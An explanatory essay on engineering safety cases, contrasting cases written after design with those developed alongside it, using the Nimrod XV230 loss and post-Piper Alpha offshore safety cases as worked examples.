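# Safety cases written after design and safety cases developed alongside it

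## What a safety case is and when it can be written

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The people who build or run the system usually write the safety case, and someone else, typically a regulator or customer, reads it before deciding whether the system may go into use. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, says that new systems in British defence, nuclear power and rail need a safety case before they can be approved.

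Engineers can begin a safety case while the system is still an idea, or write one for a system that already exists. Many safety specialists distrust cases written after the design is complete. They think such a case tends to justify whatever the engineers have built, whereas one developed alongside the design can still change it. The question of when to write the case arises for old aircraft and oil platforms, reactors, medical pumps and, more recently, AI models, whose developers have begun to write safety cases.

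Safety cases grew out of the nuclear industry of the 1950s and spread largely in response to disasters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, the 1974 factory explosion at Flixborough and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Regulators had mostly told companies which codes to follow, and a company claimed safety by following them. Newer rules require the company to make its own argument for safety (Kelly, 2003, *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*). Researchers at the University of York and at Adelard, a London consultancy, worked out what such an argument should look like only in the 1990s, and both groups already wanted engineers to build it alongside the design. Practice has been less consistent. The UK Military Aviation Authority's safety case manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a whole chapter on common pitfalls,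 several of them from the case for the Nimrod, a military aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006.

### A small example

Take an invented system, a motorised sliding gate at the entrance to a school. A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to harm. The gate's makers have found two, and their safety case looks like this:

- Top claim: the gate is acceptably safe for daily use by pupils and vehicles at this entrance.
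  - Hazard: the gate is closing while someone stands in its path. Claim: the gate stops before it can crush anyone. Evidence: records of 200 trials with a test dummy, in which the gate stopped every time.
  - Hazard: the gate is locked while people need to escape a fire. Claim: the gate unlocks whenever the power fails. Evidence: a drawing of the spring that pulls back the bolt when the current stops, and a report of 50 trials in which a technician cut the power.

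A claim is a statement about the system, or some part of it, that could turn out false. Evidence is what the claims ultimately rest on, such as test records, drawings, calculations and experience in use. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) divides arguments into deterministic, probabilistic and qualitative ones. The argument that the gate's bolt opens in a power cut is deterministic, because it follows from how the spring works, provided the spring is sound. The argument that the gate will stop for a child is probabilistic, because it is an inference from 200 successes with a dummy and has a probability attached.

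The makers have no evidence for one step in their argument, from "we have dealt with these two hazards" to "the gate is acceptably safe". The second claim follows from the first only if no other hazards matter. If children like to ride on the moving frame, for example, the test records are still true but are not enough to support the top claim.

In Britain, "acceptably" usually means that the makers have reduced the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the point at which reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) commits itself to reducing health and safety risks to that level, and also requires that they be tolerable. For the gate, adding a second light beam at toddler height for £300 would surely be reasonably practicable, and the makers ought to do it, but rebuilding the entrance to remove a small part of the remaining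 risk probably wouldn't be.

The safety case report is the document that summarises the safety case at one point in time. The MOD's procedure *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2007) defines the two terms separately, and the 2024 edition keeps the distinction. The distinction matters because, as Kelly remarks, a company can own a document called the Safety Case and still have no safety case, if nothing in the document amounts to a compelling argument.

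### From concept to operation

A large system goes through fairly standard stages: stating its purpose, comparing options, choosing a design, working out the detail, building and testing it, operating it, often for decades and with modifications, and disposing of it. For a major project, the MOD lists ten typical points at which a safety case report should appear, from approval of the first business case to disposal. Three come before the major design work is complete.

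Kelly describes a simpler scheme, taken from a British defence standard for software, in which the safety case is formally issued three times. The preliminary safety case comes out before the design is fixed and gives the scope, the main hazards known so far, the safety objectives, the intended argument and the kinds of evidence the project expects to collect. For the gate, it would list the two hazards and the planned dummy trials, but no results. The interim safety case comes out during detailed design or construction and shows which claims have support so far. The operational safety case contains the full test evidence to support use of the finished system, and its owners update it while the system is in service. A case that begins early and goes through issues like these is a staged safety case.

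Bishop and Bloomfield expect the basic structure of the argument to stay much the same from one issue of the safety case to the next, while the status of the evidence changes, so that a planned test becomes a test result. Engineers can therefore see from an early case where evidence is missing, and at the preliminary stage they can respond by changing the design.

Work on a safety case can start at three different points. If the makers of the school's gate start at the concept stage, nearly every decision is still open, including whether the entrance should have a powered gate. They also know least then, so much of what they write will be assumption.

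If they begin after the design is finished but before anyone uses the gate, the drawings are settled and the steel may be in place, but no child is at risk. Whoever approves the gate can still refuse, though that would mean delay and rework. Bishop and Bloomfield criticise safety cases written at this stage as a "bolt-on" accessory, which they say is expensive and slow to produce.

The third possibility is that the gate has been in use for fifteen years when someone asks for a safety case. Saying no now means taking away something people rely on, but the caretaker knows every way it has jammed. Engineers call equipment like this a legacy system when its design predates the current safety requirements. For such systems, the MOD prescribed a "safety appraisal", which reviews the likely risks using accident and defect records and even anecdotes, then checks the existing precautions against those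 risks.

Retrospective safety cases include both those begun after design but before first use and those begun in service. The two kinds face such different obstacles that the word "retrospective" is of little use unless the writer also specifies which kind they mean.

A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Measurement + Control* points out that if engineers analysed the hazards while they were making design decisions, preparing the case for the regulator afterwards only means packaging that analysis. We can therefore learn little from the date on a safety case report. The more useful date is when somebody first tried to work out whether the system was safe and could still act on the answer.

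### The argument against late cases

The complaint about retrospective cases is usually a bundle of several complaints. Set out as an argument, it says that by the time anyone writes a retrospective safety case:

1. changes to the design cost too much;
2. the authors presume that the system is safe;
3. design knowledge and records have been lost;
4. the document exists to obtain an approval.

Therefore the case will tend to justify the system as it stands.

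Any one of these premises would be enough to push a case towards justification, and they probably reinforce one another. Hawkins, for instance, thinks that starting after development is complete increases the pressure to show that the system is safe, which makes a biased case more likely. But the premises differ in how closely they depend on timing, and this matters because starting late can't explain a fault that early cases also have.

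Late changes cost more. The second light beam for the gate might cost £300 during design and £6,000 once contractors have laid the cables and the paving. Because the ALARP test weighs benefit against cost, a measure can be reasonably practicable during design and stop being so after installation. Someone writing a late safety case may therefore correctly report that the risk is ALARP, even though the gate is less safe than the one the school could have had. Kelly also notes that people who write the case late must argue for the design they receive, so they rely on probabilities where a different design would have allowed a deterministic argument.

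Kelly gives an example in which a late safety case still led to a redesign, which counts against the premise about cost. At Sellafield, engineers at the nuclear company BNFL took the Alpha Reduction Plant to a firm proposal before handing it to the safety department, which found hazards so significant that no convincing case was possible. The engineers redesigned the plant, again left the safety case until they had a firm proposal, and again ran into serious problems. Only the third redesign, in which the safety case was part of the design requirements from the start, produced something acceptable. Lateness made the changes expensive but didn't prevent them. The example isn't decisive, because the plant was still a proposal and nobody had to tear down a working one. Kelly does say that in extreme cases developers have had to discard finished products, though he gives no names. Whether a change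 costs "too much" therefore depends on how much expense the people with the power to refuse are willing to insist on, and so on who they are as well as on when the case is written.

The premise about presumption concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for a conclusion already held. Years of trouble-free use could easily feed this bias. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the Nimrod inquiry's finding of a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway". The MOD made a similar assumption in its official guidance, telling those appraising legacy equipment that most of the hazards, and very likely all, should already have been identified and dealt with. Nancy Leveson, an engineer and a persistent critic of safety cases, thinks the problem starts earlier, at the end of design. In a talk reported in the blog post *All we can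 do is find problems* (2020), she argued that hazard analysis can find problems but can never prove their absence, so anyone who uses it for confirmation has set the wrong psychological goal.

Retrospective safety cases would count against this premise if the people who wrote them had found unknown hazards or concluded that the system was not safe enough. The MOD's procedure expressly allows the second result as a valid outcome, but that does not mean anyone reaches it. Other evidence could show that the presumption of safety exists but does not depend on when the case is written. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research in which keeping confirmation bias out of a safety case proved extremely difficult or even impossible, and it does not limit the point to late cases. A team that has spent two years on a design, developing the safety case alongside it,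 may be as attached to that design as an operator is to an old aircraft.

The premise that knowledge gets lost seems the least doubtful of the four. The designer who chose the gate's closing speed had a reason, but if she has retired and nobody wrote it down, a later author can only guess. *Safety Case Development*, by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, reports that engineers often treat the case as a "post-construction presentation concern", and that the judgement which went into the design is then left out. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who had led the Nimrod inquiry, listed "archaeological documentary exercises" among the failings of military safety cases. But *Safety Case Development* also describes live projects in which a few key people hold the knowledge and the case omits it, so starting early doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is recorded. Time in service also produces new knowledge.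 If a team writing an in-service case could rebuild the missing rationale, or found hazards in the defect records that no designer had foreseen, the premise would be doubtful for that system.

When a finished system is waiting for approval, the company wants a document that ends the wait. Bishop and Bloomfield give the example of the computer-based protection system at the Darlington reactor in Canada. Assessing its software took around 50 person-years, probably more than writing it had, and delayed the reactor's start-up at a cost of many millions of dollars in income. Hawkins calls a document produced under this kind of pressure a paperwork exercise, and Haddon-Cave complained of "compliance-only exercises" and of cases that served as decorative "shelf-ware".

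Staged safety cases are also written to obtain approvals. Each of the MOD's early reports supports a project milestone, and a preliminary case written only to pass that milestone would be as useless as one written after design. The premise that late cases serve only to obtain approval is weaker wherever the approving body refused approval or imposed limits because of a late case, or wherever operators kept using the case after it was approved. If early cases turn out to be mere paperwork as often as late ones, the cause is what approvers ask for.

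The argument's conclusion can also be tested directly. In February 2014 Andrew Rae, a safety researcher, asked the members of a mailing list how often they had seen a safety analysis of a complete or nearly complete design reveal that the design was not safe enough and lead to a correction. He said he had seen plenty of risk analyses of finished designs, but that such problems had been found and corrected only when someone reviewed the analysis, never while it was being conducted. Ricque (2014), in *Safety Cases*, replied that in his experience of gas terminals, petrochemical works and power plants, he had never seen such an analysis done, and the objective had always been to avoid any modification.

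Two engineers' recollections are limited evidence, and Rae's suggests that a second reader may matter more than an early start. Little stronger evidence exists. Habli and colleagues find almost no systematic research on whether safety cases improve safety, and they think a controlled comparison is unlikely because no company will pay to assure the same system twice. They also reject as false the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development, though they take the worry about confirmation bias seriously. The remaining option is to examine particular systems and ask whether anyone changed the system's design, restricted its use or shut it down because of what the safety case revealed.

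## Nimrod: a safety case for an aircraft thirty years in service

The Nimrod's is probably the best-known retrospective safety case, because one of the aircraft caught fire and exploded in flight eighteen months after the case was finished. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod MR2 XV230 of the Royal Air Force (RAF) had just refuelled in mid-air over Helmand Province, Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, reports that the first warnings, of fire in the bomb bay and smoke in the elevator bay, came within 90 seconds of the end of refuelling. The crew sent a Mayday call and turned for Kandahar. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode. All 14 people on board died. The crew had no means of fighting the fire, which was in a part of the lower fuselage that was inaccessible in flight and had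 no automatic fire suppression.

The Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister specialising in aviation, to examine how the MOD had satisfied itself that the aircraft was airworthy and, more broadly, how it compiled safety cases. He reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The first Nimrods had been flying for more than thirty years when work on the safety case began, so theוcase was retrospective, of the in-service kind.

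### How fuel could reach a hot pipe

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, and XV230 was the first to enter RAF service, in October 1969. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* traces the danger to three pieces of design work. In about 1969 the manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, fitted a cross-feed duct, a pipe that carries hot air. In about 1979 British Aerospace added a supplementary conditioning pack, extra cooling equipment with its own hot duct. In about 1989 British Aerospace fitted permanent equipment for in-flight refuelling.

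The ducts passed through the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, which was beside a fuel tank but was supposed to stay free of fuel. The ducts could reach 400 degrees, and part of their hot surface was exposed, so any fuel that got into the bay could catch fire.

Most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could examine it, so the RAF's Board of Inquiry had to rely on photographs of the crash scene and on recording equipment from the aircraft. Haddon-Cave agreed with the Board that the duct had ignited the fuel. He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, with a leak from a pipe coupling as the second possibility, and he rejected the coroner's different view of the source. The source matters less for the safety case, because an analyst in 2004 needed only to ask what would happen if fuel from anywhere got into a bay with an exposed duct at 400 degrees, and whether anyone could put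 the fire out.

### Four years of work

Regulations introduced in September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for all military aircraft, including old ones. Work on the Nimrod's safety case lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review's figures as quoted in the London Review of Books.

Three organisations worked on the safety case. BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had designed and modified the aircraft, carried out the first two phases. The MOD's Nimrod Integrated Project Team was responsible for the third phase, as well as for supporting the fleet, keeping it airworthy and managing BAE's contract. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The air crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, took no part. Very few of them knew that the safety case existed, according to Haddon-Cave (2017),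 in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

In the first phase, BAE's staff identified hazards and entered them in an electronic log called Cassandra. In the second, they were supposed to assess each hazard and record what kept it under control. Nobody at BAE properly assessed entry H73, the fire hazard from the hot ducts.

When BAE handed the work over in 2004, 40% of the hazards in the log were still marked "Open", meaning nobody had yet shown them to be under control, and 30% were "Unclassified", meaning nobody had given them a risk rating. H73 was both. For many of the open entries, the only recommendation was further work. Haddon-Cave concluded that BAE had deliberately hidden the number of unfinished hazards from its customer and had given the impression that the task was complete. The project team and QinetiQ signed the work off at what he describes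 as a PowerPoint session. The team had not read BAE's reports carefully and QinetiQ's staff had not read them at all, though just counting the entries marked "Open" would have shown them that the safety case was unfinished.

The project team then rated the outstanding hazards itself, and rated H73 "Tolerable". A rating of this kind normally combines how bad the outcome would be with how likely it is. An inaccessible fire beside a fuel tank would plainly be severe, so the rating must have depended almost entirely on likelihood. According to a news report copied into the pilots' forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, George Baber, who led the project team, told the inquest that a meeting in August 2004 had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable". He said the meeting should have graded it higher and taken further action.

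In giving this rating, then, the team assumed, with little basis, that fuel would almost never meet a hot duct. Nimrods had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and the leaks had come to seem normal. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, the chapter of the Review on organisational causes, Haddon-Cave complains that nobody was monitoring trends in the leaks or had analysed earlier duct failures. Without that work, "improbable" was a guess, and it was more dangerous because the bay had no fire suppression, which the safety case also did not address.

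In November 2004 a duct of the supplementary conditioning pack burst on another Nimrod, XV227. The project team was still four months from completing the safety case, and the burst was direct evidence about one half of hazard H73. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts that the people responsible treated it as a one-off and did not consider its implications for the safety case.

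### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave attributed all this to the widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. People who believe that will naturally see a safety case as paperwork.

The belief had some basis. A safe flying record is good evidence that common faults don't bring an aircraft down, but much weaker evidence about rare faults. Suppose, using an invented figure, that after 1989 the fleet had a 5% chance each year of losing an aircraft to a refuelling fire. It would still have had about a 46% chance of getting through the next fifteen years without such a loss, though a 5% annual chance of killing a whole crew is far above any risk the MOD would have called tolerable. Human Factors 101, drawing on the Review, notes that the space shuttle Challenger and the Piper Alpha oil platform could also have passed as safe on their records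 the day before they were lost.

The Nimrod had changed during its thirty years in service, so its earlier record did not fully apply to the aircraft flying in 2004. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about fifteen years old by then. The RAF had flown the Nimrods much harder since the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and the airframes were wearing out while the MOD kept postponing their retirement.

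Haddon-Cave made a related but separate complaint about "archaeology". He found that safety cases for legacy aircraft were often only excavations of design and compliance documents from decades earlier. They described the aircraft as designed and left out the effects of ageing. According to Human Factors 101, the task for the Nimrod became showing from old documents that the aircraft was safe, and nobody was looking for gaps.

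Old documents were a reasonable place to look in this case, though. Design flaws destroyed XV230, and presumably anyone with the drawings of the dry bay could have seen a hot duct and a possible route for fuel in the same compartment. But people consulted the documents to confirm that the aircraft was safe rather than to find out how it might catch fire.

Haddon-Cave agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York, who thought it counterproductive to reconstruct for an old aircraft the full safety case that its makers should have written during development. For a legacy case, they wanted people to identify hazards and their causes, examine the existing controls, and decide which inadequate controls to work on first. This work should start from how people operate the aircraft today, because that is where the risks arise. The case should argue that the risks are controlled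 and state where they are not, since almost every system enters service with some limitations.

This would not have exempted the Nimrod. It would have replaced a large document about the past with a smaller one about present dangers, similar to the MOD's own "safety appraisal" for legacy equipment, but without the official reassurance that came with it. H73 would have been near the top of any list of those dangers.

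### How the four premises fare

The argument against late safety cases is that changes cost too much by then, the authors presume the system is safe, the relevant knowledge has been lost, and the document exists to obtain an approval. The Nimrod's safety case, supposedly the clearest illustration of this argument, supports some parts of it much better than others.

The Nimrod safety case never assessed the duct hazard properly, so it never reached the stage of costing a remedy, and cost was not why the duct was left unchanged. Even with a proper assessment, an expensive modification would have been hard to justify under the ALARP test for an aircraft with a year left, and the MOD originally planned to retire the MR2 in 2006, about a year after the safety case was finished. But the retirement date kept slipping because the replacement aircraft was late. Haddon-Cave thinks that without those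 delays XV230 would probably have left service before September 2006. An honest calculation in 2004 would have had to use a realistic retirement date, and that alone might have changed the result.

The MOD could also have reduced the risk without rebuilding the aircraft, for example by restricting air-to-air refuelling until the bay had been made safe. After the accident it took many measures on the fleet while continuing to fly it. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that ten years after the accident, the RAF took all six of its ageing Sentry radar aircraft out of use when a routine inspection found serious wiring problems. The armed forces can evidently modify or ground old aircraft once the people in charge believe there is a danger.

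The premise about presumption fits the Nimrod best, but it isn't clear that the presumption came from lateness. In 1997 the RAF ordered an independent review of the Nimrods' airworthiness, and the inspectors delivered their report in July 1998, when the aircraft were nearly thirty years old. Although they were looking at the same old fleet with the same good record, they reported too few staff, declining experience and a growing conflict between shrinking resources and the demands of keeping an old aircraft flying. Officials dismissed the report as emotive comment from the crew room.

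The 1998 inspectors were concerned with staffing and maintenance rather than the layout of the dry bay, so we can't infer that they would have found the fire hazard. But their report shows that people examining an old aircraft can reach an unwelcome conclusion. They had no contract to complete and no design of their own to defend, but nobody was required to act on what they wrote.

The loss of knowledge explains less than one might expect. Haddon-Cave lists fading corporate memory and a shrinking pool of skilled engineers among the general problems of old aircraft, but the MOD had hired the original manufacturer, the people at Kinloss knew how the Nimrod behaved in daily use, and the aircraft's defect records existed. However, the MOD had recently lost much of its capacity to use those records, for reasons unrelated to anything a designer might have forgotten since 1969. Under pressure to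 save money, its logistics organisation had cut the staff who analysed maintenance data, and the project teams had neither the people to do the work themselves nor the money to buy it in.

Unlike a finished plant waiting for permission to start up, the Nimrod was already flying, and nothing would stop if its safety case was late. The rules required a safety case, but nobody seems to have doubted that it would be approved, so no decision depended on it. Its readers apparently expected to sign it, which gave them less reason to read it than someone who could refuse permission would have had.

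Haddon-Cave listed twelve common shortcomings of military safety cases. Two of them, archaeology and ignoring the effects of age, apply only to old equipment. A third, arguing that the system is safe instead of asking why it might not be, is probably worse in safety cases written late. The other nine could also occur in a safety case begun at the start of a project. They include excessive length, obscure language, routine use of consultants, lack of input from operators, and audits of process only. Haddon-Cave pointed out that the criticisms were not new, since Lord Cullen had heard several of them about railway safety cases at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash. The comparison doesn't show whether lateness caused the shortcomings, because the railway companies were also writing about operations already under way.

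### Would a careful case have saved the aircraft?

Haddon-Cave wrote that if the people preparing the safety case had worked "with proper skill, care and attention", they would have identified and dealt with the fire risks from the duct and the refuelling equipment, and XV230 would not have been lost. That safety case would still have been written for the same aircraft at the same date, so if he is right, lateness alone can't explain the failure.

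This is a judgement made with hindsight about something that didn't happen, and it has two parts. The first is that careful authors would have recognised the danger. There is good evidence for this, because the actual authors partly did. Although they were working more than thirty years after the duct was fitted, in a process that Haddon-Cave called lamentable, they gave the hazard a number and entered it in the log. They then failed to find out how likely the fire was and what would limit it.

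It is less certain that somebody would then have dealt with the danger. The project team would have had to find money for a modification, or tell commanders in the middle of two wars that their aircraft could not refuel in the air. The fate of the 1998 report is not encouraging, but a documented risk of losing an aircraft with everyone on board would have been much harder to dismiss than complaints about staffing and morale. Baber told the inquest that if his team had known then what it knew later, it would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly.

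Starting the safety case earlier would still have helped. In 1969 a designer who had thought about leaks could have moved the duct or separated it from the fuel, probably at little cost. But the refuelling equipment, which Haddon-Cave regarded as the most likely source of the fuel, came twenty years later. A safety case written alongside the original design could not have covered it unless someone had reopened the argument for the modifications of 1979 and 1989. Both modifications were new designs, and each was a chance to ask about the dry bay before work on the aircraft began. The Nimrod therefore supports reassessing every modification at least as much as it supports starting a safety case at the concept stage.

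### Other explanations

One rival explanation is outsourcing. Haddon-Cave said the MOD had "outsourced its thinking" and recommended that the services bring all such work back in-house. At the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, an assistant chief inspector of railways had gone further, calling the use of outside consultants to produce safety cases "completely ineffective". BAE's conduct over the open hazards supports this view, as does the absence of anyone from Kinloss, who could have told the people writing the safety case about leaks.

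But outsourcing can't fully explain the safety case's failure. Haddon-Cave has said in speeches that the safety case was entirely outsourced, but his own report assigns the third phase to the MOD's project team. BAE left hazard H73 without a rating, and MOD staff then rated it tolerable. If the MOD had done all the work in-house with the same assumptions, it might well have reached the same answer.

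Incompetence is a less likely explanation, although the errors were basic. Haddon-Cave used the word, along with "complacency" and "cynicism", and criticised ten individuals: three at BAE, three in the project team, two at QinetiQ and two heads of defence logistics. But the customer and the adviser were both supposed to check the manufacturer's work, and both checks failed on the same piece of work. It would be quite a coincidence if all three organisations had happened to assign incompetent people to it. More likely they had something in common, possibly the belief that the aircraft was safe anyway, which gave all three a reason not to look hard.

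Haddon-Cave also put great weight on cuts and reorganisation. After a defence review in 1998, the organisation that supported aircraft in service had to reduce its output costs by 20% in five years. Human Factors 101 reports more than 900 cost-reducing initiatives there. Repeated restructuring followed, while the wars increased the demand for flying. Baber's job covered engineering, spare parts, staff, contracts and budgets, and colleagues described it as "awesome". The formal letter setting out his responsibilities dealt with airworthiness in the last of its 31 paragraphs. Until 2005 his immediate superiors were, in turn, a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot, none of whom could easily have questioned his engineering judgement.

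The reorganisations also removed a check that had worked. The RAF's Chief Engineer had held regular reviews at which the senior officer in charge of each aircraft type had to justify its airworthiness and answer his questions. One former official recalled that anyone who came unprepared would "get skinned alive". The reviews ended when the post disappeared, and the remaining audits dealt mostly with procedure. In September 2005, six months after the project team had completed a safety case with H73 rated tolerable, auditors praised, probably rightly, the way the team managed the data in its hazard log.

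Haddon-Cave says the pressure goes some way towards explaining why Baber and his head of air vehicle failed to give the safety case the attention it needed, but he rightly doesn't treat it as an excuse. Baber wasn't indifferent to airworthiness in general, since he successfully opposed the abolition of an airworthiness committee in December 2004. The pressure is a fairly convincing explanation for the project team's failure to read and question what it received. It is less convincing for BAE, since cuts at the MOD don't explain why a contractor would hide how many hazards it had left open.

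Some critics reject Haddon-Cave's chronology. The web page *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings* claims that the RAF's direct airworthiness budget had already been cut by 28% three times in a row, starting in 1991, and that the savings after 1998 had little or no effect on airworthiness. If each cut applied to what the previous one had left, they would have removed more than 60% of the budget in total. A companion page, *Airworthiness delegation*, disputes that the early to mid-1990s were a golden period. It quotes a letter in which the RAF's Chief Engineer of those years orders his directors to act immediately on anything that casts doubt on an aircraft's safety. On this view, the MOD had adequate rules well before the safety case, but its people didn't follow them.

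The critics are trying to win an argument with the MOD, so their budget figures need independent support. But some of Haddon-Cave's own findings support their view, because they concern breaches that could have happened on a new aircraft. The project team did not follow its own Safety Management Plan. It also did not properly appoint an independent safety adviser, although Baber had reported in June 2003 that QinetiQ held the role of independent assessor. QinetiQ then signed off the work contrary to the relevant regulations and standards.

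The rival explanations mostly add to one another. The cuts made the project team likely to be distracted, outsourcing let it leave the thinking to someone else, and the Nimrod's record made both seem harmless. The lateness of the safety case mattered mainly because a new aircraft would not have had that record. If someone with the Chief Engineer's old authority had asked in 2004 why H73 was open, the team would have had to answer.

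### What the MOD did next

The MOD commissioned a second safety case for the Nimrod. According to Human Factors 101, consultancy fees for it came to more than £3 million, at least seven times the cost of the original. Haddon-Cave had criticised military safety cases for costing far more than the risks they addressed could justify, and a lack of money seems unlikely to have been the main problem with the Nimrod's first one.

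His best-known proposal was to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. He wanted them to be short, proportionate and easy to understand, and written in-house by the services, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also proposed defining a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". If the trouble with the Nimrod was that everyone set out to confirm that the aircraft was safe, a definition based on confirmation may not fix it.

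The government accepted nearly all of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, by his own count, and in April 2010 the MOD set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying. His new name for the safety case, "risk case", did not catch on. The third issue of the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* still uses the term "safety case" and keeps almost the same definition as the old defence standard. It also makes the operator responsible for identifying and managing risks, whereas Haddon-Cave had wanted the regulator to own a single risk case for each type of aircraft.

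The military manual's chapter on pitfalls closely follows the Nimrod Review and also covers the traps that Kelly had described. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which regulates Britain's reactors, gives its inspectors an appendix on the Review's list of shortcomings and traps. According to the military manual, many later safety cases have been stores of evidence with no argument connecting it to the claim.

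The Authority's auditors found that safety cases were especially poorly understood while the forces were buying new aircraft and bringing them into service. The measures later needed to manage safety often restricted how the forces could use the aircraft. In 2016 researchers working for the Authority recommended new regulation to make safety requirements influence the purchase itself. They also recommended that the Authority have a role in endorsing safety cases at key milestones and before an aircraft goes on the military register. The Authority accepted the recommendations. The customer and its adviser had signed off the Nimrod's safety case when the aircraft had already been on the register for decades.

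## Offshore platforms and ageing reactors: late cases that could stop operation

Nimrods would have kept flying even with a poor safety case. The companies that ran Britain's offshore oil platforms and its oldest nuclear power stations also had to write safety cases for equipment that had been working for years, but they had to satisfy a regulator who could stop them from using it.

### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

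On 6 July 1988, fire and explosions destroyed Piper Alpha, a large North Sea production platform, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every offshore installation should have a safety case. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* reports that the government, on his advice, also moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator.

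*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* came into force on 31 May 1993 and covered both fixed platforms and mobile installations such as drilling rigs. Companies had until 30 November 1993 to submit safety cases for installations already in use, and HSE had two more years to decide whether to accept them. After 30 November 1995, operating an installation without an accepted safety case would be illegal. Tony Barrell, who ran HSE's offshore division, explained in Oil & Gas Journal's *Deadlines Set for New U.K. Offshore Safety Rules* that the two years were for assessing the cases and agreeing any necessary improvements, and that companies could not use them to submit late. Hansard's *Offshore Safety* records that 214 of the 215 expected cases arrived by the 1993 deadline and the other was delayed on its way from Norway.

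According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), each safety case had to show that the company had adequate systems for managing safety, and that it had reduced the risk from major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable or would do so. Companies had to support this with quantitative risk assessment, which estimates how often each kind of accident will happen and how many people it will kill. One of the main precautions was the temporary refuge, a protected area where the crew can shelter from fire and smoke until the danger passes or they can leave. The regulations also asked for particulars of any remedial work, and a company that claimed a platform from the 1970s needed none would have had to explain why.

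When something in a safety case worried HSE's assessors, they sent the company an "issue note". A level 1 note meant that HSE could not accept the case until the company had resolved the problem, and a level 2 note meant that HSE might not accept the case. By the end of March 1995 HSE had issued 13 level 1 notes and 575 level 2 notes, and companies had resolved all but 43.

### What changed offshore

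For its evaluation, HSE combined two of its own studies with three surveys by Aberdeen University. Because HSE was judging its own regulations, it let the researchers choose the companies and received only anonymised answers. The surveys were therefore partly independent, though HSE paid for them and they relied heavily on what companies said about themselves.

Nineteen companies told the researchers that they had spent or committed about £970 million between 1992 and 1995. About £780 million of this was for physical work, including £202 million for temporary refuges, £121 million for moving or separating living quarters, and £70 million for gas detection. Preparing the safety cases cost £135 million, only about a seventh of the total, so they were more than a paper exercise. The researchers estimated that the regulations had cost the whole industry between £1.19 billion and £1.36 billion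 by the end of 1995.

HSE also listed changes that companies had made or promised after its assessors raised objections. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform. Another agreed to protect the route from the refuge to the lifeboats against heat, and a third brought forward safety upgrades by up to a year. The costs ranged from about £10,000 to about £8 million. The owner of one drilling rig had failed to show that the risks to people on board were tolerable and had not committed to upgrading it. The owner withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in British waters.

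HSE estimated the effect on risk from thirteen safety cases that gave figures for before and after the planned work. Total expected deaths on the thirteen installations fell from four a year before the work to 1.19 afterwards, a reduction of about 70%. Three platforms that had started up in the 1970s accounted for 82% of the reduction, and the combined risk on the other ten fell by roughly half. The risk did not fall on one small installation that normally had nobody on board.

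The estimates came from the operators and their contractors, and some of the work was still only planned. HSE argued that many of the uncertainties would cancel out because the same methods produced both the "before" and "after" figures. That is reasonable for random errors, but a company seeking acceptance has an incentive to overstate what its planned work will achieve, and that bias would not cancel out.

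The industry itself made a bolder claim in Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Complete Safety Improvements*. The UK Offshore Operators Association said that the risk of a major disaster had fallen by 90%, and that injuries had become 44% less frequent between 1988–89 and 1993–94. Most of that period came before the regulations were in force, so the fall in injuries is weak evidence that safety cases work.

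### How much of this was due to the cases?

Companies would have done much of this work anyway. Between 1988 and 1992 the nineteen companies spent £465 million on emergency shutdown valves, most of it in 1990, because regulations from 1989, separate from the safety case regulations, required them. In the same years they spent another £289 million on other physical work, including subsea isolation valves, fire and gas detection, and fire protection. The Aberdeen researchers attributed only a little over half of the industry's extra safety spending since Piper Alpha to the safety case regulations, and many companies told them that this spending was hard to separate from the rest.

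Even that half may overstate the effect of the safety cases. A simple rule requiring a temporary refuge on every platform might have led to most of the £202 million spent on refuges. The three old platforms with the largest reductions in risk were also undergoing major modifications, partly for commercial reasons, and HSE did not claim the regulations alone had made them safer. Nine of the 21 companies in the management survey said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Of the other twelve, ten gave most of the credit to the Cullen Report, and one company called the regulations a "happy coincidence".

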